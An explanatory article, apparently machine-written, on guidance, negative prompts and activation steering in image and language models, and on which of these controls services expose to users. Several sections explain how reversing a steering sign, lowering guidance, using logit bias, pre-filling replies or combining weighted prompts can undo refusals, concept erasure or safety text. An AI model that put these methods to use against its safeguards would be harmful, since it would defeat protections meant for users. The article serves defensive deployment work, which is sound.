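# Guidance, Negative Prompts and Activation Steering: Safety Uses, Misuse and What to Expose to Users

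## How guidance, negative prompts and activation steering work

Generative models produce images or text in response to a request, usually a short written prompt. Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Changing the weights afterwards takes time, data and computing power, so developers have also built inference-time controls, which are settings that change a model's output while it runs without changing its weights ("inference" means running a trained model). The operator, the party that runs the model for others, decides which of these settings users can use.

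Most people use these controls for harmless work. An illustrator raises the guidance scale because the picture leaves out half the prompt, or types "blurry, extra fingers" into the negative prompt box. A developer adds a vector to a chatbot's activations so that it flatters users less. The same arithmetic can push a model away from nudity, violence or dangerous instructions, or towards them if the sign is reversed.

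### From noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove predicted noise step by step until a picture remains. To train one, developers mix a known amount of noise into an image and have a network predict that noise from the mixture. They adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error between the predicted and actual noise. The network also receives the image's caption, so it learns to use the text when predicting the noise.

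Generation starts from pure noise. Removing all of it at once is too hard, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, so the software removes a little at a time. Most set-ups from the time of that paper took about 50 steps, but some newer models need fewer. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) ran the image generator Flux.1 dev for 28 steps and its faster variant, Flux.1 schnell, for 4. At each step, the network outputs its estimate of the noise as a long list of numbers, and guidance adjusts that list before the software subtracts any noise.

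### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model given only a prompt tends to follow it loosely. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol strengthened the effect of a label such as "malamute" by adding an image classifier, a second network that steered each generation step towards images it would classify under that label. The classifier had to be trained separately on noisy images. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans removed the need for a classifier. They randomly blanked out some of the labels during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a label. Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse.

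With such a network, each generation step makes two predictions from the same noisy picture. Call the prediction with the prompt P and the prediction with an empty prompt N. The difference P − N is what the prompt contributes. Classifier-free guidance amplifies it:

guided prediction = N + s × (P − N)

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the N terms cancel, and the result is the plain prompted prediction P. Above 1 the result is further from the unprompted prediction than P is. Schramowski and colleagues say that s is usually above 0 and at most 20.

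Publications define the guidance scale differently, so anyone copying a value should first check the notation. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) × P − w × N, which makes their w one less than s in the formula above. "No guidance" is therefore w = 0 in their notation and s = 1 in ours. Other authors use w for s itself. Some models don't offer a real choice of scale. According to Konovalova and colleagues, the developers of Flux.1 schnell built a fixed guidance scale into the model by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's guided output. The setting of 0.0 that Konovalova and colleagues list for Flux.1 schnell therefore does not mean that the model ignores the prompt.

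A higher guidance scale reduces variety. Ho and Salimans measured this on images 128 pixels square, using two scores. The Fréchet inception distance compares a set of generated images with real ones, and lower is better. The Inception score measures how confidently a classifier recognises the images, and higher is better. Their unguided model, run for 256 steps, had a distance of 7.27 and an Inception score of 82. A little guidance (s = 1.3) improved both, to 2.43 and 158. At s = 5 the Inception score reached 421 while the distance worsened to 21.53. Each picture was a clearer example of its class, but the set had lost much of the range of real photographs. Strong guidance also produced saturated colours. Each guided step needs two runs of the network instead of one.

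The textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) still teaches this technique as one of the two basic ways to condition generation on a prompt. Older generators predict noise, while many recent ones predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move, but they combine the prompted and unprompted predictions with the same formula.

### Negative prompts

In discussing why guidance works, Ho and Salimans pointed to the minus sign. Guidance makes a picture more likely given the prompt and less likely without it, and they suggested that a subtracted term of this kind might find other uses. A negative prompt is one: a text describing what the image should not contain. The standard method, as Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, puts the prediction for the negative prompt wherever the formula had the prediction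 for the empty prompt. With Q for the prediction under the negative prompt:

guided prediction = Q + s × (P − Q)

Suppose, for example, that a picture has only two values, currently (4, 4). The network predicts noise N = (2, 1) with an empty prompt and P = (3, 1) with the user's prompt, so the prompt's contribution is P − N = (1, 0). At a guidance scale of 5, the guided prediction is (2, 1) + 5 × (1, 0) = (7, 1). If the software removes a tenth of the predicted noise in one step, the picture moves from (4, 4) to (3.3, 3.9).

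Now the user adds a negative prompt, and the network's prediction for it is Q = (2, 2). The difference P − Q is (1, −1), and the guided prediction becomes (2, 2) + 5 × (1, −1) = (7, −3). Removing a tenth of that takes the picture to (3.3, 4.3). The first value comes out as before. The second, the only one on which the negative prompt and the empty prompt disagreed, has moved the other way. (Actual software also rescales the picture at each step and may add a little fresh noise, but the guidance arithmetic is the same.)

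The effect of a negative prompt depends on the guidance scale, though the two look like independent settings in a user interface. Compared with ordinary guidance, the negative prompt shifts the result by (s − 1) times the difference between N and Q. At s = 5 the shift is four times the difference, which is why the second value in the example went from 1 to −3. At s = 1 the shift is zero and the negative prompt does nothing. Between 0 and 1 the formula mixes some of the negative prompt's own prediction into the result, so the unwanted content gains influence. A user who can lower the scale can therefore weaken a negative prompt without changing its text. The push away from the negative prompt also depends on P and Q being different, and Jain and colleagues show that adversarial prompts can bring the two close together.

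### Layers and activations

Steering acts earlier than guidance. It changes numbers inside the network while the network is still computing its prediction. Researchers developed it mainly on language models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Activations are the lists the network computes at each layer. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer reads a token's current list, computes a change and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, it holds 1,600 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

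Since each layer only adds to the stream, anyone with access to the running model can add to it too, and the later layers then work from the altered activations. This is useful because many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Texts with a given property lie further along its direction, on average, than texts without it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) saw this separation emerge about a third of the way through the layers for the behaviours they studied.

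### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The most common recipe needs two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that lacks it or shows its opposite. The developer runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

steering vector = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

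*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes this difference of means as a commonly used method and applies it with 50 examples on each side. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The examples with the behaviour give (1, 4) and (3, 4), which average to (2, 4). Those without it give (1, 3) and (3, 3), which average to (2, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (0, 1). Its first number is 0 because the first number in the activations varies within each set but has the same average in both.

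To steer, the software multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it while the model runs:

steered activation = activation + strength × steering vector

If a new input produces the activation (2, 1), a strength of +3 turns it into (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 4), and a strength of −3 turns it into (2, −2). The weights stay the same in both cases, and at strength 0 the model behaves as it did before.

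Three works from 2023 gave the technique its present form. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough to steer a model. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations on a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, the effect of a vector for weddings grew as it was added at later layers, up to layer 6, and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

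Panickssery and colleagues (Rimsky in older citations) used hundreds of pairs instead of one, because a single pair carries a lot of accidental detail. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, which selected either the behaviour or its opposite. The shared text cancelled out in the subtraction. They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. One of their vectors captured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of merit. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the vector at a multiplier of +2 and declined to recommend the diet at −2. They kept the multipliers within a limited range because larger ones made the writing worse.

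*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treats reading and changing activations as one subject. Besides adding or subtracting a vector, it describes projection, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a given direction. Projecting out (0, 1) turns both (2, 1) and (2, 50) into (2, 0). The paper also notes that a fixed vector has the weakness of pushing every input the same way, whatever the input contains. Its alternative is to run each input under two contrasting instructions and use the difference between the resulting activations as the vector for that input. This worked considerably better in their tests but required more computation.

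A strength of 2 has no meaning on its own, because methods scale their vectors differently. Panickssery and colleagues use the difference vector at its natural length, while Konovalova and colleagues first rescale each vector they add inside the image-generating network to length 1. The same multiplier can therefore have a small effect in one system and a large effect in another, so limiting it offers no protection unless the vector and the layer are also fixed.

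Developers can also obtain a direction by training a simple classifier to separate the two sets and using its weights as the vector. To find directions without choosing a behaviour first, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock. Each direction in the stock is called a feature. People can often interpret a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, for instance if nearly all of them concern weddings. A developer can then add or subtract it like any other steering vector. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) lists such features among the existing approaches to steering, but uses averaged differences. These include one for the refusal direction, along which harmful and harmless requests differ and which influences whether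 the model refuses.

### Steering an image generator

Recent image generators also use transformers, and steering works on them too. Konovalova and colleagues built steering vectors for Flux.1 from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Twenty pairs were enough for concrete objects. They found that a vector computed at the first denoising step also worked at all the later steps. Adding the vector introduces the concept into a picture, and subtracting it suppresses the concept. To avoid changing unrelated pictures, they scale the vector by how similar the user's prompt is to the concept, down to zero when the two are unrelated.

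An operator who combines steering with guidance has to decide whether to steer the prompted prediction, the unprompted prediction or both. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) derives the effect of each choice. Guidance multiplies any change in the prompted prediction by the scale, and any change in the unprompted prediction by one minus the scale. At a scale of 5, steering only the prompted run multiplies the vector's effect on the prediction by 5. Steering only the unprompted run multiplies it by −4, which pushes the picture the opposite way. If the vector changes both predictions equally, the net factor is 1. A vector tested at one guidance scale can therefore behave quite differently at another.

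### Direction, strength and sign

All these additive controls have the same three parts.

| Control | Direction | Strength | What sets the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Prompted minus unprompted prediction | Guidance scale | The sign of the scale |
| Negative prompt | Prediction for the prompt minus prediction for the negative prompt | The same guidance scale | Which text goes in which box |
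| Activation steering | A vector, usually computed in advance | Multiplier | The sign of the multiplier |

The direction in guidance changes at every step because the network recomputes both predictions from the current state of the image, so guidance adapts to the image as it forms. An ordinary steering vector stays fixed once computed, which makes it easier to inspect before use.

The last column matters most for safety. Subtracting a vector that captures harmful behaviour protects against that behaviour, but changing a single minus sign turns the same vector into an attack. With a negative prompt, a person only has to swap the two texts to make the unwanted content the goal. Schramowski and colleagues, whose method steers pictures away from a written description of unsafe content, state that reversing the direction could yield a model that produces mainly such content. Projection has no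 sign to reverse, but someone still chooses which direction to remove, and it can be one that refusals depend on.

### How tests count failures

Researchers usually measure how well a control protects a language model by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that produce harmful output under a given test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The tester sends each request up to a fixed number of times, a judge marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker, and the request counts as a success if any one response is a success. Reports of the rate should therefore include the number of attempts, because more attempts can raise the rate even if the model is no weaker. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, 90 tries give it about a 60% chance of succeeding at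 least once.

The judge, usually another program, matters as much. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and their responses. A judge that only searched for fixed phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time. The best judge, a large language model with written instructions, agreed 90.7% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises the harder problem that studies seldom define clearly what counts as undesirable output. Without a definition, nobody can establish whether a judge is accurate. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the requests, the attempts and the judge were the same.

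Two collections of test requests recur in this research. I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for the image generator Stable Diffusion, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues gathered them by searching a public gallery for images on those themes. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic language by an automated measure, so a filter for bad words would let nearly all of them through. JailbreakBench contains 100 requests for misuse of a language model in ten categories, 55 new and the rest from earlier collections. It also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics, to test whether a model refuses too much. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

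## Who can set each control in a deployed system

Because a reversed sign can turn a protective control into an attack, safety depends partly on who can reach the sign. Often several companies stand between a model's developer and the person typing a prompt, and each can pass a setting on, narrow its range or hide it. For any one control, four parties matter:

- The operator runs the model and can change everything about how it runs, including settings that nobody outside the company sees.
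- A business customer builds a product on the operator's service. Its software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) and can set whichever fields the operator accepts.
- An end user uses that product and reaches only the fields that the business customer passes on.
- A weight holder has a copy of the model and runs it on their own machines, where no other party's limits apply.

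One company can hold two of these positions. A firm that downloads an open model and offers it on a website is both a weight holder and an operator.

### Making the list

An operator should base its list of controls on the request format, which is the set of fields its servers accept, because a customer's software can send any accepted field even if the website shows only a prompt box. For each field, the operator should record who can send it, what they can change (the text, strength, sign, layer or number of prompts), and which protection the change could undo.

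| Control | What a party may be able to change | What the change could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | Strength, and sign if the range includes negative numbers | A safety text used as a negative prompt, which has no effect at a scale of 1 |
| Negative prompt | Text | The operator's safety text, if both use the same slot |
| Several weighted prompts | Text, number of prompts, strength and sign of each | Concept erasure, which changes a model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject |
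| Safety level | Strictness of the filters around the model | Blocking of borderline requests and images |
| Temperature | Amount of randomness | A refusal that is likely but not certain |
| Logit bias | Choice of tokens, strength, sign | Refusals, if their usual opening words become unlikely |
| Pre-filled answer | First words of the model's reply | Refusals, because the reply has already begun |
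| Token probabilities | Nothing, since the party only reads them | Nothing directly, but they help an attacker measure progress |
| Steering vector or feature | Direction, strength, sign, layer | Refusals, or steering that the operator applied |

To pick its next token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature is a number that divides every score before the conversion, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose a reply can open with only two words, and the one that begins a refusal has a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, that probability falls to about 91%, and replies that skip the refusal become about nine times as common.

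Logit bias adds a chosen number to the score of a chosen token. Adding −5 divides the token's odds by about 148, which lowers a probability of 50% to below 1%. A user with this setting can target particular words, while temperature affects all of them.

With a pre-filled answer, the sender writes the start of the reply and the model continues from there. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. Reading them doesn't change the output, but someone trying many versions of a harmful request can use them to see which version makes a refusal least likely, even when the model refuses every time.

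Feature steering lets a user choose the direction as well as the strength, and a feature with a harmless label may still affect refusals. Researchers have tested one such interface, from the interpretability company Goodfire, and the results are in the section on checking steering vectors.

Some fields change the prompt text indirectly. Google's Imagen image generators had an option, on by default, that let a language model rewrite the customer's prompt before generation. If an operator adds safety wording in a rewriting step like this, a customer who can switch off the step can also remove the wording.

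### An example with three parties

Developers who build an app on FLUX.2 [flex], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, can set the fields listed in Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [flex]*. The guidance scale runs from 1.5 to 10, with a default of 5, and the number of steps runs from 1 to 50. Safety tolerance, which controls how strictly the service filters requests and finished images, runs from 0 (strictest) to 5, with a default of 2. Developers who want a tolerance above 5 have to ask Black Forest Labs. There is no field for a negative prompt.

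The card company's server determines which controls visitors can set. If the server copies every field from the visitor's browser into its own request, a visitor who edits what the browser sends has the same access as the company. If the server accepts only the prompt and sets the tolerance and guidance scale itself, the visitor can't change those settings. The website can look identical in both cases.

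Staff inside the card company also have different access, because Black Forest Labs lets administrators assign roles. One role can view everything but change nothing. Another can also generate images on the provider's website, but cannot manage API keys, the secret codes programs send with their requests. Anyone who holds a key can send any value the service accepts. When an administrator removes a member, the keys that person used stay active until someone replaces them, so a former employee who kept a key could still request images at the loosest tolerance.

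### One slot for two parties

Standard negative prompting combines a prediction for the prompt with a prediction for the negative prompt, so it has room for only one negative text. If the operator uses that slot for a safety text, users can no longer use it to avoid blur or extra fingers, but leaving it open to users gives up the protection.

The two-number example from the previous section shows what happens when both parties try to use it. At a guidance scale of 5, the guided prediction was (7, 1) without a negative prompt and (7, −3) with one. Now treat that negative prompt as the operator's safety text, so that the protection consists of the second number's drop from 1 to −3. A user types "blurry", and the software puts this in the slot instead. If the network's prediction for "blurry" is (1, 1), the result is

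(1, 1) + 5 × (2, 0) = (11, 1)

The second number is back at 1, the value it would have without the safety text. The user meant no harm and got no error message from the software.

Joining the operator's safety text and the user's text in one slot keeps the safety words, but the network makes a single prediction for the combined text, and the user's half influences it. The operator tested the safety text alone and does not know how strongly the combination pushes away from unsafe content.

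Separate terms remove the conflict. The software starts from ordinary guidance and subtracts each text's own contribution:

guided prediction = N + s × (P − N) − a × (Q − N) − b × (R − N)

N and P are still the predictions for the empty prompt and the user's prompt. Q is the prediction for the operator's safety text, R is the prediction for the user's negative prompt, and a and b are their respective strengths. With a and b both at 4, the example gives (11, −3). The first number changes as the user wanted, while the operator's protection still applies to the second. This takes four runs of the network at each step instead of two. Safe Latent Diffusion, the subject of the next section, also uses a separate term for the safety text.

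Even then, the operator has to prevent users from changing *a*. If *a* is 0, the safety text has no effect, and if it is negative, the picture is pushed towards the content the safety text describes.

### What image services expose in late 2026

Google does not support negative prompts in the Gemini models that replace Imagen. Imagen models had a single field for them, which customers might want because a model given "no people" in the main prompt may read "people" as something to include, as Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* explains. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* lists negative prompts as unsupported and calls them "a legacy feature", but gives no further reason. A newer Chinese edition of the guide, *从 Imagen 迁移到 Gemini Nano Banana 模型*, gives 17 August 2026 as the shutdown date for all Imagen models.

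Customers had lost the field before that, since no Imagen 4 model supported it. Google's documents differ on when support ended. The migration guide lists the field as unsupported starting with imagen-3.0-generate-002, while Google's *ImagenGenerationConfig interface* lists it as unsupported only in later versions. A customer who depended on the field in that version could have found out whether it worked only by testing it.

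The same migration removed other settings, with different effects on safety. Imagen customers on Google Cloud could switch off the invisible watermark that identifies a picture as AI-generated. Gemini image models always add it, so customers can no longer turn off this protection. Imagen also let customers exclude people from pictures or allow only adults. The Gemini models have no such setting and generate people by default, so a children's app that relied on it now needs another way to restrict images of people. Google states no reason for either change.

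Customers cannot always change a setting that appears in the documentation. Google Cloud listed three filter levels for Imagen and warned that the loosest "might increase objectionable content". But in its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, it told customers to contact their account team for the ability to change a threshold. Anyone listing controls should therefore try each one from an ordinary customer account. The Gemini image models still have safety settings, in a different format.

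Black Forest Labs offers no negative prompts for FLUX.2 either. Its page *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, updated in June 2026, advises customers to describe what they want to see instead, such as "empty street, deserted scene" rather than "no people". The page gives no reason, and the company's prompting tips add only that its models respond to what a prompt describes and not to a list of things to avoid.

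The company has also lowered the most permissive safety tolerance with each generation, from 6 for FLUX.1 to 5 for FLUX.2 and 4 for FLUX 3 video, without stating a reason. The service rejects any higher value with an error, so a customer cannot exceed the limit by editing the request. The filters may not be stricter, however, because a tolerance of 4 for video may let through as much as a 6 did for FLUX.1 images.

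The business customer decides within those limits. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* suggests that customers try a higher tolerance if the filter blocks content that is appropriate for their use. The company does not charge for blocked requests, and its responses name the categories that triggered the filter, such as violence or self-harm. This helps honest customers correct mistaken blocks, but it also lets someone probing the filter try many wordings for free and learn from each failure.

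Stability AI, the company behind recent versions of Stable Diffusion, has offered much more control. Its *Stability.ai REST API (v1)*, the reference for an older interface, describes requests with any number of prompts, each with its own positive or negative weight, so customers can in effect add as many negative prompts as they like and set the strength of each. One example gives "A lighthouse on a cliff" a weight of 0.5 and "land, ground, dirt, grass" a weight of −0.9.

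*Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (Petsiuk and Saenko, 2024) found that users who could combine several weighted prompts could restore concepts that developers had erased from a model, even without access to the model's weights. The paper cited Midjourney and Stability AI as services that offered multiple prompts at the time. An operator who relies on concept erasure should therefore list the number of prompts as a separate control, even if each prompt's weight has a modest limit.

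### The host decides too

Hosts can offer different settings for the same model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Stability.ai Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* lists one prompt and one negative prompt, each of up to 10,000 characters, but no prompt weights or guidance scale. Replicate, another host, offers a negative prompt and a guidance scale from 1 to 10 for the same model.

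If a business keeps a safety text in the negative prompt slot on Replicate and lets its users set the guidance scale, they can switch off the text without seeing or editing it, because the minimum scale of 1 cancels the negative prompt. On Bedrock, users have no scale to lower, but they could still change the text if they gained control of the slot.

Resellers of FLUX.2 [flex] also pass settings on to their customers. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* advertises adjustable steps, guidance and prompt rewriting. fal's *Flux 2 Flex* keeps Black Forest Labs' guidance range but lowers the default from 5 to 3.5, so a request that doesn't set guidance runs at a lower strength through fal than through Black Forest Labs. fal's example request also includes the safety tolerance and a separate field for enabling a safety checker.

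| Model and host | Negative text | Guidance scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI's older v1 interface | Any number of prompts with negative weights | 0 to 35, default 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on AWS | One negative prompt | No field |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on Replicate | One negative prompt | 1 to 10, default 5 |
| FLUX.2 [flex] from Black Forest Labs | Not supported | 1.5 to 10, default 5 |
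| FLUX.2 [flex] from fal | Not supported by the model | 1.5 to 10, default 3.5 |

A limit chosen for one model may not suit another. Black Forest Labs' example request for FLUX.1 Fill, an older editing model, sets guidance to 30, three times the maximum for FLUX.2 [flex].

### Negative prompts in distilled models

A guidance-distilled model produces an already guided result in a single run of the network. This can be faster, but a service that runs the model only once per step has no second run in which to apply a negative prompt.

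The documentation is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. A copy of Stability AI's reference on the documentation site Apifox includes a warning that the negative prompt does not work with sd3-large-turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3, but the warning does not mention distillation. Neither Black Forest Labs nor Google gives distillation as the reason for dropping negative prompts from its newer models.

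An operator can test whether a model's negative prompt field works by generating pictures with and without a negative prompt, keeping the prompt and the seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) the same. If repeated runs without a negative prompt give identical pictures, and adding one still changes nothing, the field has no effect and safety text placed in it would protect nobody.

Someone who has the weights of a distilled model can restore the negative prompt by running the model a second time at each step, with the negative text as its prompt, and combining the two results with the usual guidance formula. This doubles the computation and may make the pictures worse, because the developer did not train the model for a second round of guidance. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some FLUX.2 models, including [klein] 4B and [klein] 9B. Its limits on safety tolerance and its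 lack of a negative prompt field apply to customers of its own service, but someone who runs the downloaded weights can choose any text, strength, sign or layer and can leave out the filters.

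## Setting safety guidance in an image generator

Safety guidance is a guidance term, set by the operator, that pushes generation away from a description of unsafe content. The original method is Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. That model is several generations old, but researchers still build on the method. For example, *Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) aims to improve it and one other safeguard.

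### A third prediction

Ordinary guidance combines two predictions at each step, N for the empty prompt and P for the user's prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, Q, for a safety text. Schramowski and colleagues modelled their text on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. It lists 20 terms, among them "hate", "nudity", "weapons" and "cruelty", and an operator can add or remove terms without retraining anything. The software then subtracts part of what the safety text contributes:

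guided prediction = N + s × (P − N − m × (Q − N))

Here s is the usual guidance scale, and m is a factor between 0 and 1. The software calculates m separately for every number in the prediction at every step, so it can apply safety guidance to some parts of the picture and not others. A negative prompt can't be selective in this way, and using one for safety takes up a slot that users may want.

In the earlier two-number example, N = (2, 1), P = (3, 1) and s = 5, so guidance without protection produces (7, 1). If the safety text gives Q = (1, 2), using it as a negative prompt produces (11, −3), which changes both numbers. If m is 0 for the first number and 1 for the second, Safe Latent Diffusion produces (7, −4), which leaves the first number the same as without protection.

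The separate term also has an effect at a low guidance scale. At s = 1 a negative prompt does nothing, but the formula above still subtracts m × (Q − N), provided the software computes guidance at that setting. The separate term requires three runs of the network per step instead of two.

### Threshold, scale, warm-up and momentum

The threshold determines where the push applies. For each number, the software subtracts Q from P. If the result is below the threshold, it assumes the prompt is leading that part of the picture towards unsafe content and applies the push. Otherwise, it sets m to 0. Schramowski and colleagues call the threshold the most important setting and recommend values from 0 to 0.03. The test is crude because it uses the signed difference, so it counts a number as unsafe when P is far below Q as well as when the two are nearly equal.

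The safety scale determines how strongly the software applies safety guidance. To get m, the software multiplies the size of the difference between P and Q by the scale and caps the result at 1. A difference of 0.005 reaches the cap at a scale of 200, and a difference of 0.0002 reaches it at 5,000. The cap makes high scales fairly harmless to the picture, and the recommended range is 100 to 3,000.

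Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, object that this rule gives the smallest push where the user's prompt and the safety text produce the closest predictions, which is where the picture is most likely to be unsafe. A high scale makes the affected range very narrow but doesn't remove it.

The formula printed in the paper contains an error that would affect anyone who programs the method from it. It takes the larger of 1 and the scaled difference, but the text describes a cap, which requires the smaller. At a scale of 1,000, the printed version would turn the second number in the example into −4,999. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) supports the cap, since it describes the method's effective strength as always below the ordinary guidance scale.

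Warm-up is the number of initial steps before the software applies safety guidance. The early steps determine the image's composition, so a long warm-up preserves it and limits the changes to details. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 steps and never more than half the total.

Momentum strengthens a push that keeps pointing the same way, which helps when unsafe content fills much of the picture. The software keeps a running average of past pushes and adds a share of it to the current one:

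push = m × (Q − N) + momentum scale × average

new average = decay × average + (1 − decay) × push

The average starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. With a momentum scale of 0.5 and a decay of 0.7, a push that would otherwise stay constant grows to about 1.7 times its original size after seven steps and levels off at twice its original size.

### Four presets

Schramowski and colleagues combined these settings into four presets.

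| Setting | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Safety scale | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Warm-up steps | 15 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Momentum scale | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decay | – | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

There is no single recommended default, because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different protection. The weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in an oil painting, which could suit a service for adult artists. The medium preset tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini. The strong preset adds more clothing and is still meant to preserve the rest of the picture, so it is the natural starting point for a general audience.

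Max lacks that restraint, with a threshold, safety scale and warm-up all outside the recommended ranges. Its threshold of 1 lets the push reach almost every number. If m is 1 everywhere and momentum is ignored, the formula becomes N + s × (P − Q), which differs from the negative-prompt formula only in its first term. This fits the authors' observation that Max often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does. They suggest Max for sensitive uses such as children's apps, together with a checker that examines each finished image.

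### The original test

Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, or about 47,000 images per configuration. They used the safety text with all 20 terms throughout. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it: Q16, which detects a broad range of inappropriate content, or NudeNet, which they set to flag only exposed genitalia.

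| Share of images flagged | All prompts | Sexual | Violence | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Negative prompt | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Weak | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Max | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The strong and max presets protect better than a negative prompt. The paper claims this for its method as a whole, but the medium preset did no better than a negative prompt, and the weak one did much worse. The reason to use either of those two is that they change the picture less.

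Most of the images behind the 0.09 for Max were probably harmless. Q16 is conservative and flags some unobjectionable pictures, and the paper's estimated false-positive rate for the classifiers is roughly the same as the rate measured for Max. The test therefore could not have registered much further improvement. It also could not show that the true rate was zero, and even a 1% rate would mean 470 unsafe images out of 47,000.

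False positives inflate the other figures too. If the classifiers miss nothing and wrongly flag 9% of harmless images in every condition, the true rate falls from about 33% without protection to about 4% with the strong preset. This correction is rough because the false-positive rate depends on the pictures. In later tests with the same prompts, the same two classifiers flagged as few as 4% of another model's images.

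Averages also hide the worst prompts. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the share of images that classifiers would flag for the worst of 25 prompts, meaning the one with the most flagged images. The share was 96% without protection, 72% with the strong preset and 60% with Max. An operator should therefore check results prompt by prompt rather than rely on the overall rate.

A smaller experiment tested a bias in the training data. The researchers combined the word "body" with the names of 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. Stable Diffusion produced nudity in 35% of the images on average but in more than 75% of those for Japan. The strong preset lowered the average to 9.25% and Japan's figure to 12%. Some bias remained, as countries whose images contained more nudity without the preset still tended to have more with it.

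### The cost in image quality

Safety guidance moves even harmless pictures further from real photographs, as measured by Fréchet inception distance (lower is better). On ordinary captions, the distance was 14.43 without protection, then 15.81, 16.90, 18.28 and 18.76 for the presets from weak to max.

Schramowski and colleagues showed people pairs of images made with and without safety guidance. For every preset, people judged the guided image equal or better in quality about 63% of the time, and equal or better in matching the prompt about 60% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues infer a slight preference for the guided images. But these figures count ties in the guided image's favour, so quality would also score 63% if about a quarter of the answers were ties and the rest split evenly. The study is good evidence against a large loss of quality and weaker evidence for a gain.

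Kim and colleagues later measured a larger increase in the distance on the same model, from 25.04 to 36.47. This is a rise of 46%, compared with 30% for Max in the original test. The absolute values are not comparable because the two teams used different numbers of images.

### What the model has to know

Safety guidance relies on what the generator has already learned, because the push is a multiple of Q − N, the difference the safety text makes to the prediction. If a model had never learned what "weapons" look like, adding the word would barely change its prediction, and the software would have almost nothing to subtract.

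Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all potentially inappropriate images from training data, because they expect this to damage a model's ability to recognise such material and avoid it at run time. They still want developers to curate the data where it reinforces harmful patterns, as in the Japanese example.

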